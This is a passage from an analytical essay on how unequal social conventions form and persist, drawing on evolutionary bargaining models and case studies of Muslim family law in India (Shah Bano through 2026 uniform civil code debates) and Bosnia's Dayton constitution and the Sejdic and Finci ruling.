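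This changes when people belong to visible groups. Suppose half the people are green and half yellow, and everyone can make different demands of the two colors. Greens and yellows can now settle into a convention in which yellows demand 6 of greens and greens demand 4 of yellows. Nothing is wasted, because people can use color to coordinate their demands. A green who demands 5 of a yellow gets nothing, so even greens who resent the convention have a reason to follow it. Yellows can follow it without thinking less of greens, as long as they notice that demanding 6 of greens succeeds.

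Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and Peyton Young built an early bargaining model of this process. Their agents remember their partners' recent demands and choose the best reply. *Persistence of discrimination* (2017) recounts that they interpreted the unequal outcome as the emergence of classes, with the group that demands more as the upper class. The agents learn only from the payoffs from their demands, unlike artificial agents that learn norms from sanctions.

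The unequal convention also resembles what the freezing claim describes. When a green asks for 5 and a yellow asks for 6, the bargain fails because the demands add up to more than ten. But a bystander who takes the convention for granted will blame the green, because only the yellow asked for the usual amount. The clergymen in Birmingham reasoned in much the same way about the marches.

### Why a small group can fall behind

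The groups in this example are the same size, so neither is more likely to get the better terms. In *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, Bruner shows that a difference in size alone can put one group at a disadvantage. He calls this the cultural Red King effect, after a result in biology in which the species that evolves more slowly gains more from a partnership.

If a minority makes up a tenth of a population that mixes at random, its members deal with the majority in nine encounters out of ten, while majority members deal with the minority in only one. The minority therefore has much more reason to adapt to the other group, and adapts sooner. What it learns depends on which demand earns the most before any convention exists. Against partners who demand 4, 5 and 6 equally often, a demand of 4 always succeeds and earns 4, a demand of 5 earns 3⅓ on average, and a demand of 6 earns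 2 on average. So the minority learns to demand 4, and the majority, adapting later, learns that it can get 6.

When the two groups were the same size, nearly 60% of Bruner's simulations ended in equal shares, and the rest divided evenly between the two unequal conventions. When the minority was 1% of the population, it got the smaller share in about 62% of runs and the larger share in fewer than 7%.

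Which group does better depends largely on the demands available. If people can ask for 2, 5 or 8, asking for 2 earns so little that 8 is a better opening demand, and fast learners may benefit. In *The Cultural Red King Effect*, O'Connor (2017) found that minorities then did somewhat better than majorities, although equal shares were the most common result. But making the model more realistic usually turned the effect back against the minority. One addition was aversion to risk, which makes a small certain share more attractive and tends to be stronger among people with less money. Another was suspicion of strangers. In a population of 20 with 18 in the majority and demands of 3, 5 and 7, the majority ended up taking 7 in 20% of runs when nobody was suspicious. That share of runs rose to about 85% as people became more likely to open with a high demand toward a group they had never dealt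 with.

O'Connor (2025), in *Dynamics of Inequity*, cites some evidence that the effect occurs among people, from an experiment she ran with Aydin Mohseni and Hannah Rubin. In each of 14 sessions, two people bargained repeatedly with members of a group of six, and nobody knew that there were groups. Participants could choose only 4 or 6. At first both groups chose 4 about equally often, but in the last 20 of 100 rounds the smaller group chose it 69% of the time and the larger group 50%. The sample was small, and the smaller group chose 4 more often in only nine sessions. The experimenters had left out the option of 5 because people are strongly drawn to equal splits. The results suggest that group size can matter when no fair option is available, but not that it would overcome a norm of equal shares.

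### What unequal fallbacks add

Group size is a poor explanation of some of the worst cases. The philosopher Dan Hicks points out in *White Supremacy and Evolutionary Games* (2019) that slaveholders were often the minority. In 1788 the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, had about 25,000 Europeans and 700,000 slaves. If being outnumbered put a group at a disadvantage, the Europeans should have given way. Hicks allows that a model could give the larger group so little bargaining power that the minority came out ahead, but then power would explain the result, despite the opposing effect of group size.

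This is a serious objection to treating group size as a general explanation of racial hierarchy, but it does little to weaken the bargaining claim, which is about power. These models usually represent a difference in power as a difference in fallback payoffs. *Power, Bargaining, and Collaboration* (Bruner and O'Connor 2016) applies the idea to academic research. LSE's *If Evolution Favours Fairness, Why Does Inequality Persist?* gives the example of a professor who hardly notices when a joint project falls through and a graduate student whose career may depend on it. When two groups in such positions learn to bargain, the group with less to lose is more likely to end up with the larger share.

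A good fallback can win a person better terms because it gives her little reason to learn to give way. LaCroix and O'Connor illustrate this with two players who each remember the other's last four demands and choose whatever would have earned the most against them. One player remembers demands of 5, 6, 6 and 6. If she gets nothing when a bargain fails, asking for 4 would have earned her 16 in total, asking for 5 would have earned 5, and asking for 6 nothing, so she asks for 4. Her opponent, who remembers only demands of 4, asks for 6, and they continue like this indefinitely. But if she gets 4 when a bargain fails, asking for 5 would have earned 17, against 16 for either alternative, so she asks for 5. In the run the paper describes, they then fail to agree twice before he gives way, and she ends up with 6. That outcome depended on some random choices, but it could not have happened if she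 got nothing from failed bargains.

The advantage can spread to people who have no power themselves. In one version of the model, a few members of a group had a fallback of 4.5, and everyone bargained with random members of the other group for 100 rounds before settling down with a permanent partner. By the end, 90% of the powerful members demanded 6 from their partners. So did 31% of the other members of their group, about twice the share that LaCroix and O'Connor would expect if nobody had been powerful. Their partners had learned from bargaining with the powerful members and applied what they learned to the whole group. This may help explain why a wife who earns as much as her husband often still does more of the housework.

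An early advantage can also grow. O'Connor's survey describes a model in which a group that does well in earlier bargains has a better fallback in later ones. In this model, one group always ended up with a lasting advantage. Fallbacks can also differ for other reasons. A review of her book *The Origins of Unfairness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews mentions control over essential food and violence against women.

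The last example illustrates a problem that Hicks raises. The models represent each encounter as a choice, but slaves could not choose whether to work for their owners. A modeler can include the punishment for refusing in the payoffs, as with the landlord who can burn down a house. This predicts reasonably well who gets what, but it leaves out the domination itself. O'Connor acknowledges that her models do not capture the oppression that Charles Mills described in his history of colonialism and slavery.

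### What the simulations can establish

The percentages above are shares of simulated runs. They depend on where the runs started, how the agents learned and which demands the modeler allowed, so they don't measure how many real societies have unfair conventions. In Nautilus' *Minority Groups Lose When They Collaborate with Power*, O'Connor answers "maybe" when asked whether her models play out in the real world, but adds that we can at least learn from them how easily inequity can emerge.

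Different assumptions can favor fairness. Torsell's *Egalitarianism and Evolution* models a population in which some people care only about their own share and others also dislike unequal outcomes. Those who dislike inequality took over under a broad range of conditions. In one version of the model, if the possible demands are 2.5, 5 and 7.5, a fair-minded person who takes 2.5 while the partner takes 7.5 values the result at only 1.25, and so has less reason to accept the smaller share. Torsell's population has no visible social categories, so the result does not contradict O'Connor's, but it shows how much an outcome can depend on what a modeler assumes people want.

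A model can still disprove a general claim by providing one counterexample. Robert Nozick held that a distribution of wealth is just if it results from just acquisitions and just transfers. O'Connor says the exchanges in her models arguably meet this standard, yet whole groups end up with less for no reason that could justify it. The same example counts against defenders of modus vivendi who take everyone's acceptance as a sign that the terms are fair, and against critics who assume that someone must have designed every unequal settlement.

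O'Connor goes further and says that we should expect unfairness. Her models assume only that there are social categories, that people treat the categories differently, and that people learn to do what benefits them. Differences in power make unequal outcomes more likely. Her argument is plausible, but it relies on the observation from history and social science that such differences are common. In Bruner's simulations with equal groups, fairness was still the most frequent result.

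### When people can tip a convention

A defender of coexistence-first pluralism can reply, following Rutherford, that terms stay open to revision, so an unequal convention need not last. The models give this reply a little support. A run of mistakes by agents can move a population from one convention to another, but O'Connor found that this is highly unlikely when mistakes are reasonably rare. A deliberate effort to change the convention is more likely to succeed.

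Centola, Becker and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested how large such an effort must be. They formed ten groups of 20 people and paid them to agree on a linguistic norm. Once a group had agreed, confederates of the experimenters pushed for a different norm. According to Atlas of Science's *The 25 percent tipping point for social change*, committed minorities of 17, 19 and 21% had no substantial effect, while minorities of 25% or more succeeded. The threshold depends on the properties of each social system. Nobody in these groups had anything to lose from the new norm, whereas yellows who take 6 would have to give some of it up.

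Suppose that some greens in the demand game refuse to accept 4 and always ask yellows for 5, and that yellows cannot tell these holdouts from other greens. A yellow who asks for 5 always gets it. A yellow who asks for 6 gets nothing from holdouts, and so averages less than 5 once more than one green in six is holding out. That threshold is low, but each holdout gets nothing instead of 4 from every yellow who still asks for 6. A green who considers only her own payoff has no reason to hold out until more than four yellows in five ask for 5.

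Power makes it harder for greens to change the convention by holding out. If yellows still get 4 when a bargain fails, they do better by asking for 5 only when more than half of greens hold out. If yellows can also inflict a loss of 4 on anyone who refuses, each holdout is worse off by 8 units per failed bargain instead of 4. More extreme terms have a mixed effect. When the convention gives yellows 9 and greens 1, more than four in nine greens have to hold out before yellows give way, but each holdout gives up only 1 unit per failed bargain.

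A movement can also change what each side gets if bargaining fails. King's planned Easter boycott would have made failure more expensive for Birmingham's merchants. If a boycott moves Nash's disagreement point from (4, 0) to (1, −1), the weaker side's share rises from 3 to 4, even though the boycott also hurts its supporters. This is probably the best reply from these models to the pessimistic reading of the bargaining claim, since the weaker side can improve its terms without becoming as strong as the other. But a movement needs room to organize and protest, which the Birmingham settlement of 1962 took away.

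O'Connor's recommendations follow the same logic. She expects little from anti-bias training on its own, because even a person with no prejudice does best by following the convention. She favors redistributing wealth, protecting the political influence of marginalized groups and giving their members places to communicate and coordinate. She also suggests loosening the categories themselves. In models by Mihaela Popa and colleagues, unfair conventions could not survive when people were free to change groups, because those getting less joined those getting more. Powerful groups have an incentive to prevent this, and in other models they learn to rely on visible markers that are hard to change, such as race.

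None of these measures removes the conditions under which unequal conventions form, so O'Connor thinks of equity as something people have to keep working at. Rutherford could agree. But if an early advantage improves the stronger side's fallback, the longer the convention lasts, the more holdouts are needed to change it, and a weaker side that delays its demands for the sake of peace may find them harder to win later.

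## Muslim family law in India and the position of women

In bargaining models, everyone in a group usually has the same interests, so better terms for the group benefit every member. But real communities have internal hierarchies. When a state lets a community run some of its own affairs, political theorists call the community's less powerful members an internal minority. Muslim family law in India is one of the cases they discuss most. About one Indian in seven is Muslim, and most Indian Muslims marry, divorce and inherit under religious rules that favor husbands over wives and sons over daughters.

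### How religion came to govern the family

In 1772 Warren Hastings, who governed Bengal for the East India Company, directed the Company's courts to decide cases about marriage, inheritance and caste by the Quran for Muslims and by Hindu scriptures for Hindus. Over the next century the British replaced most other Indian law with their own codes, but they usually left family law to religion, partly because they feared that interference would provoke unrest.

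Muslims' actual practice often differed from written religious law. In Punjab, for example, many Muslims followed local customs that kept daughters from inheriting land. The Shariat Application Act of 1937 replaced such customs with Islamic law. Religious scholars campaigned for the Act, and some women's groups supported it because Islamic law gave a daughter half her brother's share, which was better than nothing. But the Act exempted farmland, India's main form of wealth. The official reason was that farmland was a matter for the provinces, though the exemption also suited landowners who would otherwise have had to divide their estates.

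The framers of India's constitution debated family law around the time of Partition, when hundreds of thousands died in communal violence. Hansa Mehta and Amrit Kaur, two of the few women in the Constituent Assembly, wanted citizens to have an enforceable right to a uniform civil code, a single family law for people of all religions. Their colleagues on the subcommittee on fundamental rights outvoted them. In November 1948 several Muslim members asked the assembly to exempt personal law, as Indians call religious family law, from any such code, but the assembly refused. It adopted Article 44, which directs the state to "endeavour to secure" a uniform code, but no court can enforce the article. B. R. Ambedkar, who steered the constitution through the assembly, defended the state's power to legislate on the family. But he suggested that a first code might apply only to people who opted for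 it, and he said a government would be mad to use its power in a way that drove Muslims to rebel. Parliament reformed Hindu family law in 1955 and 1956, despite fierce opposition from Hindu conservatives, and left Muslim law unchanged.

This was coexistence-first politics, and there was a good case for it. A minority that had just lived through massacres had reason to distrust a legislature where the majority could always outvote it. Muslim women shared that fear. They also bore most of the burden of the arrangement, because the rules the state agreed to leave alone were largely about them.

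### Shah Bano's claim

Shah Bano married Mohammed Ahmed Khan, a lawyer, in 1932, and they had five children. According to the Supreme Court of India's judgment in her case, *Mohd. Ahmed Khan vs. Shah Bano Begum and Ors* (1985), he drove her out of their home in 1975. In April 1978 she asked a magistrate in Indore to make him pay her 500 rupees a month. She relied on Section 125 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, which lets a magistrate order a man with sufficient means to support his wife, or a divorced wife who has not remarried, if she cannot support herself. That November Khan divorced her by talaq, which a Muslim husband can carry out alone. He then argued that he owed her only her mahr, the sum a husband promises his wife when they marry, and support during the iddat, a waiting period of about three months after a divorce. He deposited 3,000 rupees with the court to cover the mahr.

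The magistrate awarded her 25 rupees a month. In 1980 the High Court raised this to 179.20 rupees, less than 4% of what she said Khan earned. He appealed, and in April 1985 five Supreme Court judges ruled for her. They held that Section 125 applies to people of every religion and overrides personal law where the two conflict. Khan had relied on an exception for a woman who has already received whatever her personal law grants her on divorce. The judges held that mahr did not meet this exception, because it is a mark of respect for a wife and a man does not divorce his wife out of respect.

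This was enough to decide the appeal, but the five judges, none of whom was Muslim, also read two verses of the Quran as imposing a duty to provide for a divorced wife. They repeated an old allegation that the "fatal point in Islam" was its degradation of women, along with a Hindu lawgiver's remark that women do not deserve independence. They also urged the state to enact a common civil code, which they thought would help national integration.

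Muslims argued on both sides of the case. The All India Muslim Personal Law Board, an unelected body made up mostly of male religious scholars and community leaders, sided with Khan. It told the Supreme Court of India that a destitute divorcee should look to her relatives for support, including nephews and cousins. Danial Latifi, a Muslim lawyer, represented Shah Bano, and Begum Temur Jehan, a social worker among Muslim women in Delhi, intervened on her side.

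Months of mass protest followed, and in December 1985 the governing Congress party lost by-elections in places where Muslim votes mattered. Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi had at first let a Muslim minister, Arif Mohammad Khan, defend the judgment in parliament. He then worked out a new law in consultation with the Board, and Khan resigned.

By then Shah Bano had renounced her victory. In *Shahbano* (1989), the literary scholars Zakia Pathak and Rajeswari Sunder Rajan discuss an open letter that she issued in November 1985. In it she said that religious leaders from Indore had come to explain the Islamic law of divorce to her, and that as a Muslim she now rejected the judgment. If an observer may infer acceptance from behavior, as Horton suggests, she had accepted the old terms. Williams's critical theory principle would discount an acceptance reached in this way. But she may have been sincere.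 She had to go on living among her neighbors at a time when many Muslims felt under attack, and she could well have valued their respect more than 179 rupees a month.

The Muslim Women (Protection of Rights on Divorce) Act of 1986 required a man to make "a reasonable and fair provision" for his former wife within the iddat. If she could not support herself afterwards, a magistrate could order the relatives who stood to inherit from her to support her. If they could not, the duty passed to the state's Wakf Board, which oversees Muslim charitable endowments. She could use the ordinary law, Section 125, instead only if her former husband agreed.

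These events fit the voice claim closely. The government wanted peace with people who could organise mass protests and swing elections, and divorced women could do neither. In 1973 a minister had told parliament that any demand to change Muslim law should come from the Muslim community itself. He presumably meant to respect a minority, but he did not say who could make such a demand on the community's behalf. Shah Bano had made such a demand, and Latifi and Jehan had supported her, but the government treated the Board's answer as the community's.

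### How women regained the right to support

Latifi challenged the 1986 Act, and the Supreme Court of India decided his case 15 years later in *Danial Latifi & Anr. vs. Union of India* (2001). The government's lawyer argued that personal law was a legitimate basis for discrimination. The Board's lawyer said the main object of the Act was to undo the Shah Bano judgment. The judges agreed that the Act appeared to be intended to let husbands avoid paying after the iddat, but they upheld it by giving it nearly the opposite meaning. They reasoned that the Act required a husband to make provision *within* the iddat but did not limit the provision to that period. He therefore had about three months to arrange enough to support his former wife for the rest of her life, or until she remarried. The judges added that the Act would have appeared to violate the constitution if they had accepted the Board's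 reading, because it would have denied Muslim women a remedy that all other women had.

This ruling left the Board with its statute and gave divorced women most of what Shah Bano had won. A defender of modus vivendi could fairly claim it as a success, since each side could read the same words in its own way. But it counts against any claim made in 1986 that peace required freeing husbands from the duty, because the court restored much the same duty in 2001 without a comparable upheaval. Several High Courts had already done so. Politics had changed by 2001, and a technical ruling provokes less protest than one that many Muslims took as an insult to their religion. This suggests that the danger in 1985 came at least partly from how the judges wrote their ruling, and that they could have protected Shah Bano at less risk.

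In *Shayara Bano v. Union of India* (2017), India's Supreme Court considered instant triple talaq, in which a husband ends a marriage at once by saying or writing the word for divorce three times. The All India Muslim Personal Law Board regarded the practice as sinful but valid, and argued that a man who could not divorce quickly might murder his wife instead. The Bharatiya Muslim Mahila Andolan, a Muslim women's organization, argued against the practice. Its study *Seeking Justice Within Family* (2015) surveyed 4,710 Muslim women and found that about 92% opposed oral, unilateral divorce. The Board countered with petitions that it said millions of Muslim women had signed. Neither figure is conclusive evidence of what Muslim women wanted, because campaigners on each side chose whom to ask.

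Three of the five judges struck the practice down, two because it was arbitrary and one because he thought it had no basis in Islamic law. In 2019 parliament made pronouncing it a crime, with up to three years in prison. In *Mohd. Abdul Samad v. State of Telangana* (2024), two judges held that the 1986 Act had never taken away a divorced Muslim woman's right to use Section 125. She can now claim under either law without her husband's consent. Shah Bano had won the same remedy 39 years earlier.

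Other inequalities are still before the courts. A husband can divorce his wife unilaterally through slower forms of talaq, and a petition to the Supreme Court seeks safeguards on all of them (Hindustan Times, *SC seeks Centre's response on plea to frame guidelines governing all forms*, 2026). The Court has also asked the government to respond to a petition to ban polygamy among Muslims (webindia123, *Supreme Court issues notice to Centre on plea seeking ban on polygamy*, 2026). A third challenge concerns women's smaller shares of inheritance, but the judges indicated that it may have to wait for a ruling on the Hindu temple at Sabarimala, which barred women of menstruating age (Mehta, *Muslim Inheritance Challenge May Hinge On Sabarimala Verdict*). That ruling could determine how far courts may intervene in religious practice and personal law, and its likely deadline is December 18, 2026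 (Bar & Bench, *Supreme Court likely to pronounce verdict in Sabarimala reference case by December*).

The freezing claim is therefore only partly right about India. Muslim family law has changed a good deal since 1986, but mostly because individual women fought court cases, often for years, against the leaders the state had accommodated. Most divorced women have neither the money nor the time to do that.

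### A choice between rights and culture

The political theorist Susan Moller Okin offered a general explanation of cases like this in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997). She argued that liberals who defend group rights focus on differences between groups and neglect differences within them and what happens at home. Yet children learn a culture mainly at home, and religious and cultural rules are largely about marriage, sex, children and inheritance, so letting a group govern its own culture often gives men more control over women. The leaders who negotiate for a group are usually older men, and older women may help enforce the rules they grew up under. Okin concluded that women, especially younger women, must take part in any negotiation over group rights.

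The negotiations of 1986 plainly failed that test. But Okin also wrote that women in a strongly patriarchal minority might be better off if their culture died out, though she preferred that it reform itself. The Muslim legal scholar Azizah al-Hibri replied that Okin spoke about women of other cultures without having listened to them. The Indian record supports al-Hibri on this point. Lawyers for the women's side in Latifi's case told the Supreme Court of India that the 1986 Act was un-Islamic as well as unconstitutional, and many of the women who opposed triple talaq argued from the Quran for better Muslim law. A critic who equates Muslim culture with whatever the Board defends gives the Board the authority that these women disputed. Anyone who tries to respect a community's norms, including a developer whose AI model answers questions about caste or gender, has to decide whose version of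 them to follow.

In *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001), the legal scholar Ayelet Shachar describes women in Shah Bano's position as having to choose between their rights and their culture. A woman who follows her community's law gives up protections that other citizens have, but she risks her standing in the community if she turns to the state. Shachar calls this the paradox of multicultural vulnerability, because measures that protect a group from the majority can expose some of its members to more harm within the group. She thinks this happens most in family law, because groups use it to decide who belongs, through rules about whom women may marry and whose children count as members.

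Her other main example is the US case *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978). Julia Martinez belonged to the Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American tribe in New Mexico, and had married a Navajo man. A 1939 tribal ordinance admitted the children of men who married outsiders but not the children of women who did, so her children could not vote in tribal elections or inherit her home, although they had grown up in the Pueblo. She tried for years to persuade the tribe to change the rule and then sued. The Supreme Court held that federal law did not allow such a suit against a tribe in federal court, and left the matter to the tribe's own institutions. It had a serious reason to defer, since a court that could rewrite membership rules would have great power over a people whom the United States had already conquered. But the ruling sent Martinez back to institutions she had already exhausted. The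 rule was also fairly recent. Before 1939 the Pueblo had judged mixed marriages case by case, so the Court's deference protected one council's decision at least as much as an old tradition.

### What a right to leave is worth

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas, whose works include *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992) and *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), is one of the boldest defenders of group autonomy. He argues that a community has authority over its members only because they are willing to live under it, not because groups as such have rights. In his view, outsiders should therefore leave a community alone as long as its members are free to go. Kukathas admits that some communities will treat people badly, but he fears that a state with the power to correct them all could impose a single mistake on everyone. He also insists that members can be free to leave even when they would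 lose a great deal by leaving.

Okin replied in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that the people with most reason to leave are often the least able to. In many patriarchal groups, girls get less schooling than boys, marry earlier, and grow up with little idea of another life. Women may have no income and may lose their children if they leave. She added that a credible threat to leave gives a person influence inside the group. In Nash's bargaining model, a woman's fallback would be her life outside the community, so a right of exit does most for women with education and earnings, who already have better terms.

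Kukathas could say that a bad fallback is a misfortune and does not make anyone unfree. He may be right about what freedom means, but this does not help him with the voice claim. People who stay because they have nowhere to go have not shown that they accept the rules.

In India the official way to avoid religious family law is the Special Marriage Act of 1954, which lets a couple of any religion marry under civil law. The 1986 Act does not apply to these marriages. But both partners have to choose a civil marriage, and officials publish a notice 30 days in advance, which gives relatives time to stop it. A woman whose religious marriage has gone wrong cannot move it under civil law on her own. Shah Bano had married 22 years before the 1954 Act existed. Her husband had put her out after she had run his household for more than 40 years, and she needed money to live on rather than a way to leave.

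An earlier episode is more favorable to Kukathas. Under the Islamic law that British courts applied, a wife could rarely obtain a divorce, but her marriage ended if she renounced Islam. In the early twentieth century some women in northern India did this to escape their husbands, as Rohit De recounts in *Mumtaz Bibi's Broken Heart* (2009). Alarmed religious scholars then supported the Dissolution of Muslim Marriages Act of 1939, which let a wife seek divorce on grounds such as cruelty and failure to support her. The threat that women would leave Islam had won better terms for those who stayed. But under the same Act, renouncing Islam no longer ended a wife's marriage by itself, so religious leaders had also used the state to block this way out of marriage. Members can rely on a right to leave only if someone protects it against their leaders. The state is the most likely protector, but Kukathas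 wants to keep it small.

### Sharing authority between the state and the group

Shachar would rather have the state and the group share authority over the same people. She divides family law into parts that are usually handled together. A religious body could decide questions of status, such as who is married and by what ceremony, while the state decides how a couple divide their property and who owes support. Neither has a monopoly, and a member who cannot get an adequate remedy from one can turn to the other at points that both have agreed on in advance. Shachar hopes that religious authorities will then improve their rules to keep their members.

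Indian law since 2024 looks rather like Shachar's plan. A Muslim couple can marry and divorce under Islamic rules, while a magistrate can order support under the ordinary law. By the plan's standards, the main fault of the 1986 Act was that it offered a choice of laws and let the husband block it. Indian courts are stricter than Shachar about who can decide marital status. In September 2026 the Chhattisgarh High Court held that a private sharia body had no authority to decide a Muslim woman's marital status (Vaishya 2026, *Sharia Body Can't Determine Muslim Woman's Marital Status Or Dissolve Marriage*).

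This seems a better answer than exit because it lets a woman claim support without ceasing to be a Muslim, but status and money are hard to keep apart. A husband who can end the marriage at will can use that power to win arguments about money, even if a court would later make him pay something. A woman also has to be willing to use the state's law. Shah Bano had an enforceable award from India's highest court, but pressure from her community made her disown it. Shachar expects competition for members to restrain religious leaders, but they have little to fear from it while they can punish a member for going elsewhere.

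### Rescue by the majority

A uniform civil code would spare women the choice between two legal systems. Many Indian feminists supported one in the 1970s and 1980s. Some drew back in the 1990s, after the code became a leading demand of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), the Hindu nationalist party that now governs India.

In *Can the Subaltern Speak?* (1988), the postcolonial feminist Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak summed up the colonial account of the British ban on widow burning as white men saving brown women from brown men. British officials used the widows' suffering to justify their rule, Indian traditionalists answered that the widows wanted to die, and hardly anyone recorded what the widows thought. Pathak and Sunder Rajan found a similar story in the Shah Bano affair, with Hindu men saving Muslim women from Muslim men.

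The feminist lawyer Flavia Agnes also objects, on practical grounds, that Hindu law is a doubtful model. Until 2005 Hindu daughters in most of India had no equal right by birth to joint family property. Hindu law has banned polygamy since 1955, but some Hindu men still take second wives. Because these marriages are void, the men have been able to argue in court that they owe the women nothing. A Muslim second wife is lawfully married and can claim support. A ban on polygamy can therefore hurt some of the women it is supposed to protect. Polygamy is uncommon in both communities. In the National Family Health Survey of 2019–21, 1.9% of married Muslim women and 1.3% of married Hindu women said that their husband had another wife.

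The BJP has pursued a uniform civil code state by state. By November 2026, only Uttarakhand, which enacted its law in February 2024, had fully implemented one, although Goa has long had a common civil code (Thakur, *UCC to be implemented across India, government committed, says Meghwal*, 2026). The home minister, Amit Shah, expects codes before 2029 in all 21 states that the BJP and its allies govern. President Droupadi Murmu has approved codes for Gujarat and Assam that ban polygamy and give sons and daughters equal property rights (Hindustan Times, *After Uttarakhand, Gujarat and Assam UCC Bills cleared by President Murmu*, 2026). Gujarat's code will take effect only when the state government sets a date (Kshatriya, *Gujarat UCC Bill gets President Murmu’s assent, to come into force*, 2026).

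Inheriting as much as her brother would be a large gain for a Muslim daughter in Gujarat, whatever the legislators' motives. But parts of the code are hard to explain by concern for women. It exempts the Scheduled Tribes, the official term for India's Indigenous peoples, although tribal women too may live under unequal customs. The constitution specially protects the customs of some tribal peoples, which is a reason for the exemption, but one based on coexistence. The code also requires unmarried couples who live together to register, and to report when they separate. Kshatriya notes that it gives legal rights to the children of such couples. But the registration requirement also makes it harder for a woman to leave quietly with a man her family rejects, which weakens the right of exit that is supposed to protect her.

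The debate over a similar code in Madhya Pradesh in July 2026 came close to what postcolonial feminists had feared. IANS's *MP Assembly passes Uniform Civil Code Bill amid opposition protests* (2026) describes the chief minister, Mohan Yadav, announcing the end of separate religious laws and leading his party's legislators in chants of "Jai Shri Ram," a Hindu devotional slogan that is now also a nationalist rallying cry. Arif Masood, an opposition legislator, asked for the exemption that the tribes had received. Yadav claimed that 76% of Muslim women and 40% of Muslim men supported the code. If those figures are roughly right, the men who oppose it in the name of the community do not speak for most of its women. But those women had not chosen Yadav to represent them either, just as they had not chosen the Board in 1986.

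But suspicion of the majority can go too far. If Muslim women must do without equal inheritance until Hindu nationalists stop asking for it, they are in much the same position as in 1973, when the government told them to wait for the community. It is probably better to judge each reform by what it would do for the women concerned, and to let them write as much of it as possible. In 2014 the Bharatiya Muslim Mahila Andolan published its own draft Muslim family law. The draft, which no Indian legislature has enacted, would ban polygamy and instant divorce and keep the Islamic marriage contract.

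## Bosnia's constitution since the Dayton peace

Women in India who wanted better family law could at least turn to a parliament and courts with the power to change it. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, the terms of the peace are the constitution, and nobody can amend them without the consent of parties that benefit from them. This makes the country a good test of the freezing claim. It is also a hard case for critics, because the peace ended one of the deadliest wars in Europe since 1945.

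### A peace treaty with a constitution attached

Bosnia left Yugoslavia in 1992, after a referendum that most Bosnian Serbs boycotted. Its three largest communities were the mostly Muslim Bosniaks, the mostly Orthodox Serbs and the mostly Catholic Croats. Serb forces backed by Belgrade seized most of the territory and killed or expelled people from the other groups. For about a year, Bosniaks and Croats also fought each other. Ljiljana Mijović, who later held Bosnia's seat on the European Court of Human Rights, put the number of dead or missing at 100,000 or more. Almost 1.3 million people, 28% of the prewar population, became refugees abroad. In July 1995, Serb troops murdered about 8,000 Bosniak men and boys at Srebrenica.

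That November the presidents of Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia agreed on a settlement at an air force base near Dayton, Ohio. It divided Bosnia into two largely self-governing "entities," the Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina, where most people are Bosniaks or Croats, and the Republika Srpska, where most are Serbs. One annex to the settlement is Bosnia's constitution, which shares central power among the three "constituent peoples." The Presidency has three members, a Bosniak and a Croat from the Federation and a Serb from the Republika Srpska. Both chambers of parliament must approve every law. Voters elect the House of Representatives without ethnic conditions. Legislators in the entities choose the House of Peoples, which consists of five Bosniaks, five Croats and five Serbs.

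The constitution also contains several vetoes. If three of a people's five delegates declare that a bill would destroy a vital interest of that people, the bill needs a majority among each people's delegates. Three of the fifteen delegates can therefore usually stop a law. Two-thirds of the members from either entity can block a decision in either chamber. A member of the Presidency who loses a vote can appeal to legislators from the same entity or people, and two-thirds of them can cancel the decision.

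These devices addressed a real fear. Serbs had lost the vote on independence, and Bosniaks and Croats had since suffered attacks by armed neighbors. A guarantee that nobody could outvote them on vital matters gave all three sides a reason to stop fighting, and the war has not resumed. In 2005 the former enemies gave up control of their separate armies and formed a single one.

### People without an army

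The constitution classes everyone who does not identify as a Bosniak, a Croat or a Serb as "Others." This category includes Jews, Roma, many children of mixed marriages, and people who would rather identify simply as citizens. They cannot sit in the House of Peoples or the Presidency. The Presidency is also closed to Serbs who live in the Federation and to Bosniaks and Croats who live in the Republika Srpska.

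According to census figures in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Kovačević v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2025), the Others made up 3.7% of Bosnia's 3.53 million people in 2013, or about 130,000. Roughly 257,000 more belonged to a constituent people but could not stand for the Presidency from the entity where they lived. Together, the two groups were about one resident in nine. The figures also reflect the effects of the war. Between 1991 and 2013, the Bosniak share of the population in what is now the Republika Srpska fell from 28% to 14%, and the Serb share in the Federation from 17.6% to 2.5%. The residence rules are therefore hardest on people who stayed despite attempts to drive them out, or who came back.

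Mijović points out that people in Bosnia declare their own ethnicity, with no test of ancestry or religion. A Jewish politician could call himself a Bosniak and run. But he would have to disown his identity to get what his neighbors have by right, and if many people did this, the seats would no longer guarantee anything to the groups they are meant to reassure.

The negotiators adopted the ethnic restrictions knowingly. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009), the restrictions were not among the principles that the parties had agreed on in September 1995. The international mediators reportedly accepted them later, and reluctantly, because some of the warring parties insisted. Bosnians never voted on the constitution, and the authorities never officially published it in the country's languages. Mijović writes that other ethnic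 groups had not taken sides in the war and that the settlement set them aside until a calmer time. This fits the bargaining claim well, because Roma and Jews had no army and so nobody needed their signature to stop the fighting.

The mediators added a clause giving the European Convention on Human Rights "priority over all other law" in Bosnia, hoping it would allow the country to phase out the restrictions. In two decisions in 2006, however, Bosnia's Constitutional Court held that the Convention did not override the constitution itself. Later that year it heard a complaint from Ilijaz Pilav, a Bosniak doctor from Srebrenica, which is in the Republika Srpska. Election officials had refused to let him run for the Presidency. The court rejected his complaint because it found the restriction justified "at this moment."

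### What the European Court decided

Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, monitored the treatment of Roma for an international mission in Bosnia. Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, had run the state's civil service agency and was its ambassador to Switzerland. In January 2007, officials confirmed to Finci that he could not run for the Presidency. Both men complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled for them in December 2009, by 14 votes to 3 on the House of Peoples and 16 to 1 on the Presidency.

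The judges did not deny that peace could be a reason for discrimination. The 2009 judgment describes a fragile ceasefire after a war marked by genocide, when peace required the consent of the three peoples. It says this could explain, "without necessarily justifying", the absence of other communities from the talks. But the Court was judging whether Bosnia could keep the rules, not whether the negotiators had been right to adopt them. It thought the exclusion had become disproportionate. Bosnia had merged its armies, joined NATO's Partnership for Peace and won a seat on the United Nations Security Council. Power could also be shared in ways that did not shut anyone out completely. And in 2002 Bosnia had promised to review its election law within a year.

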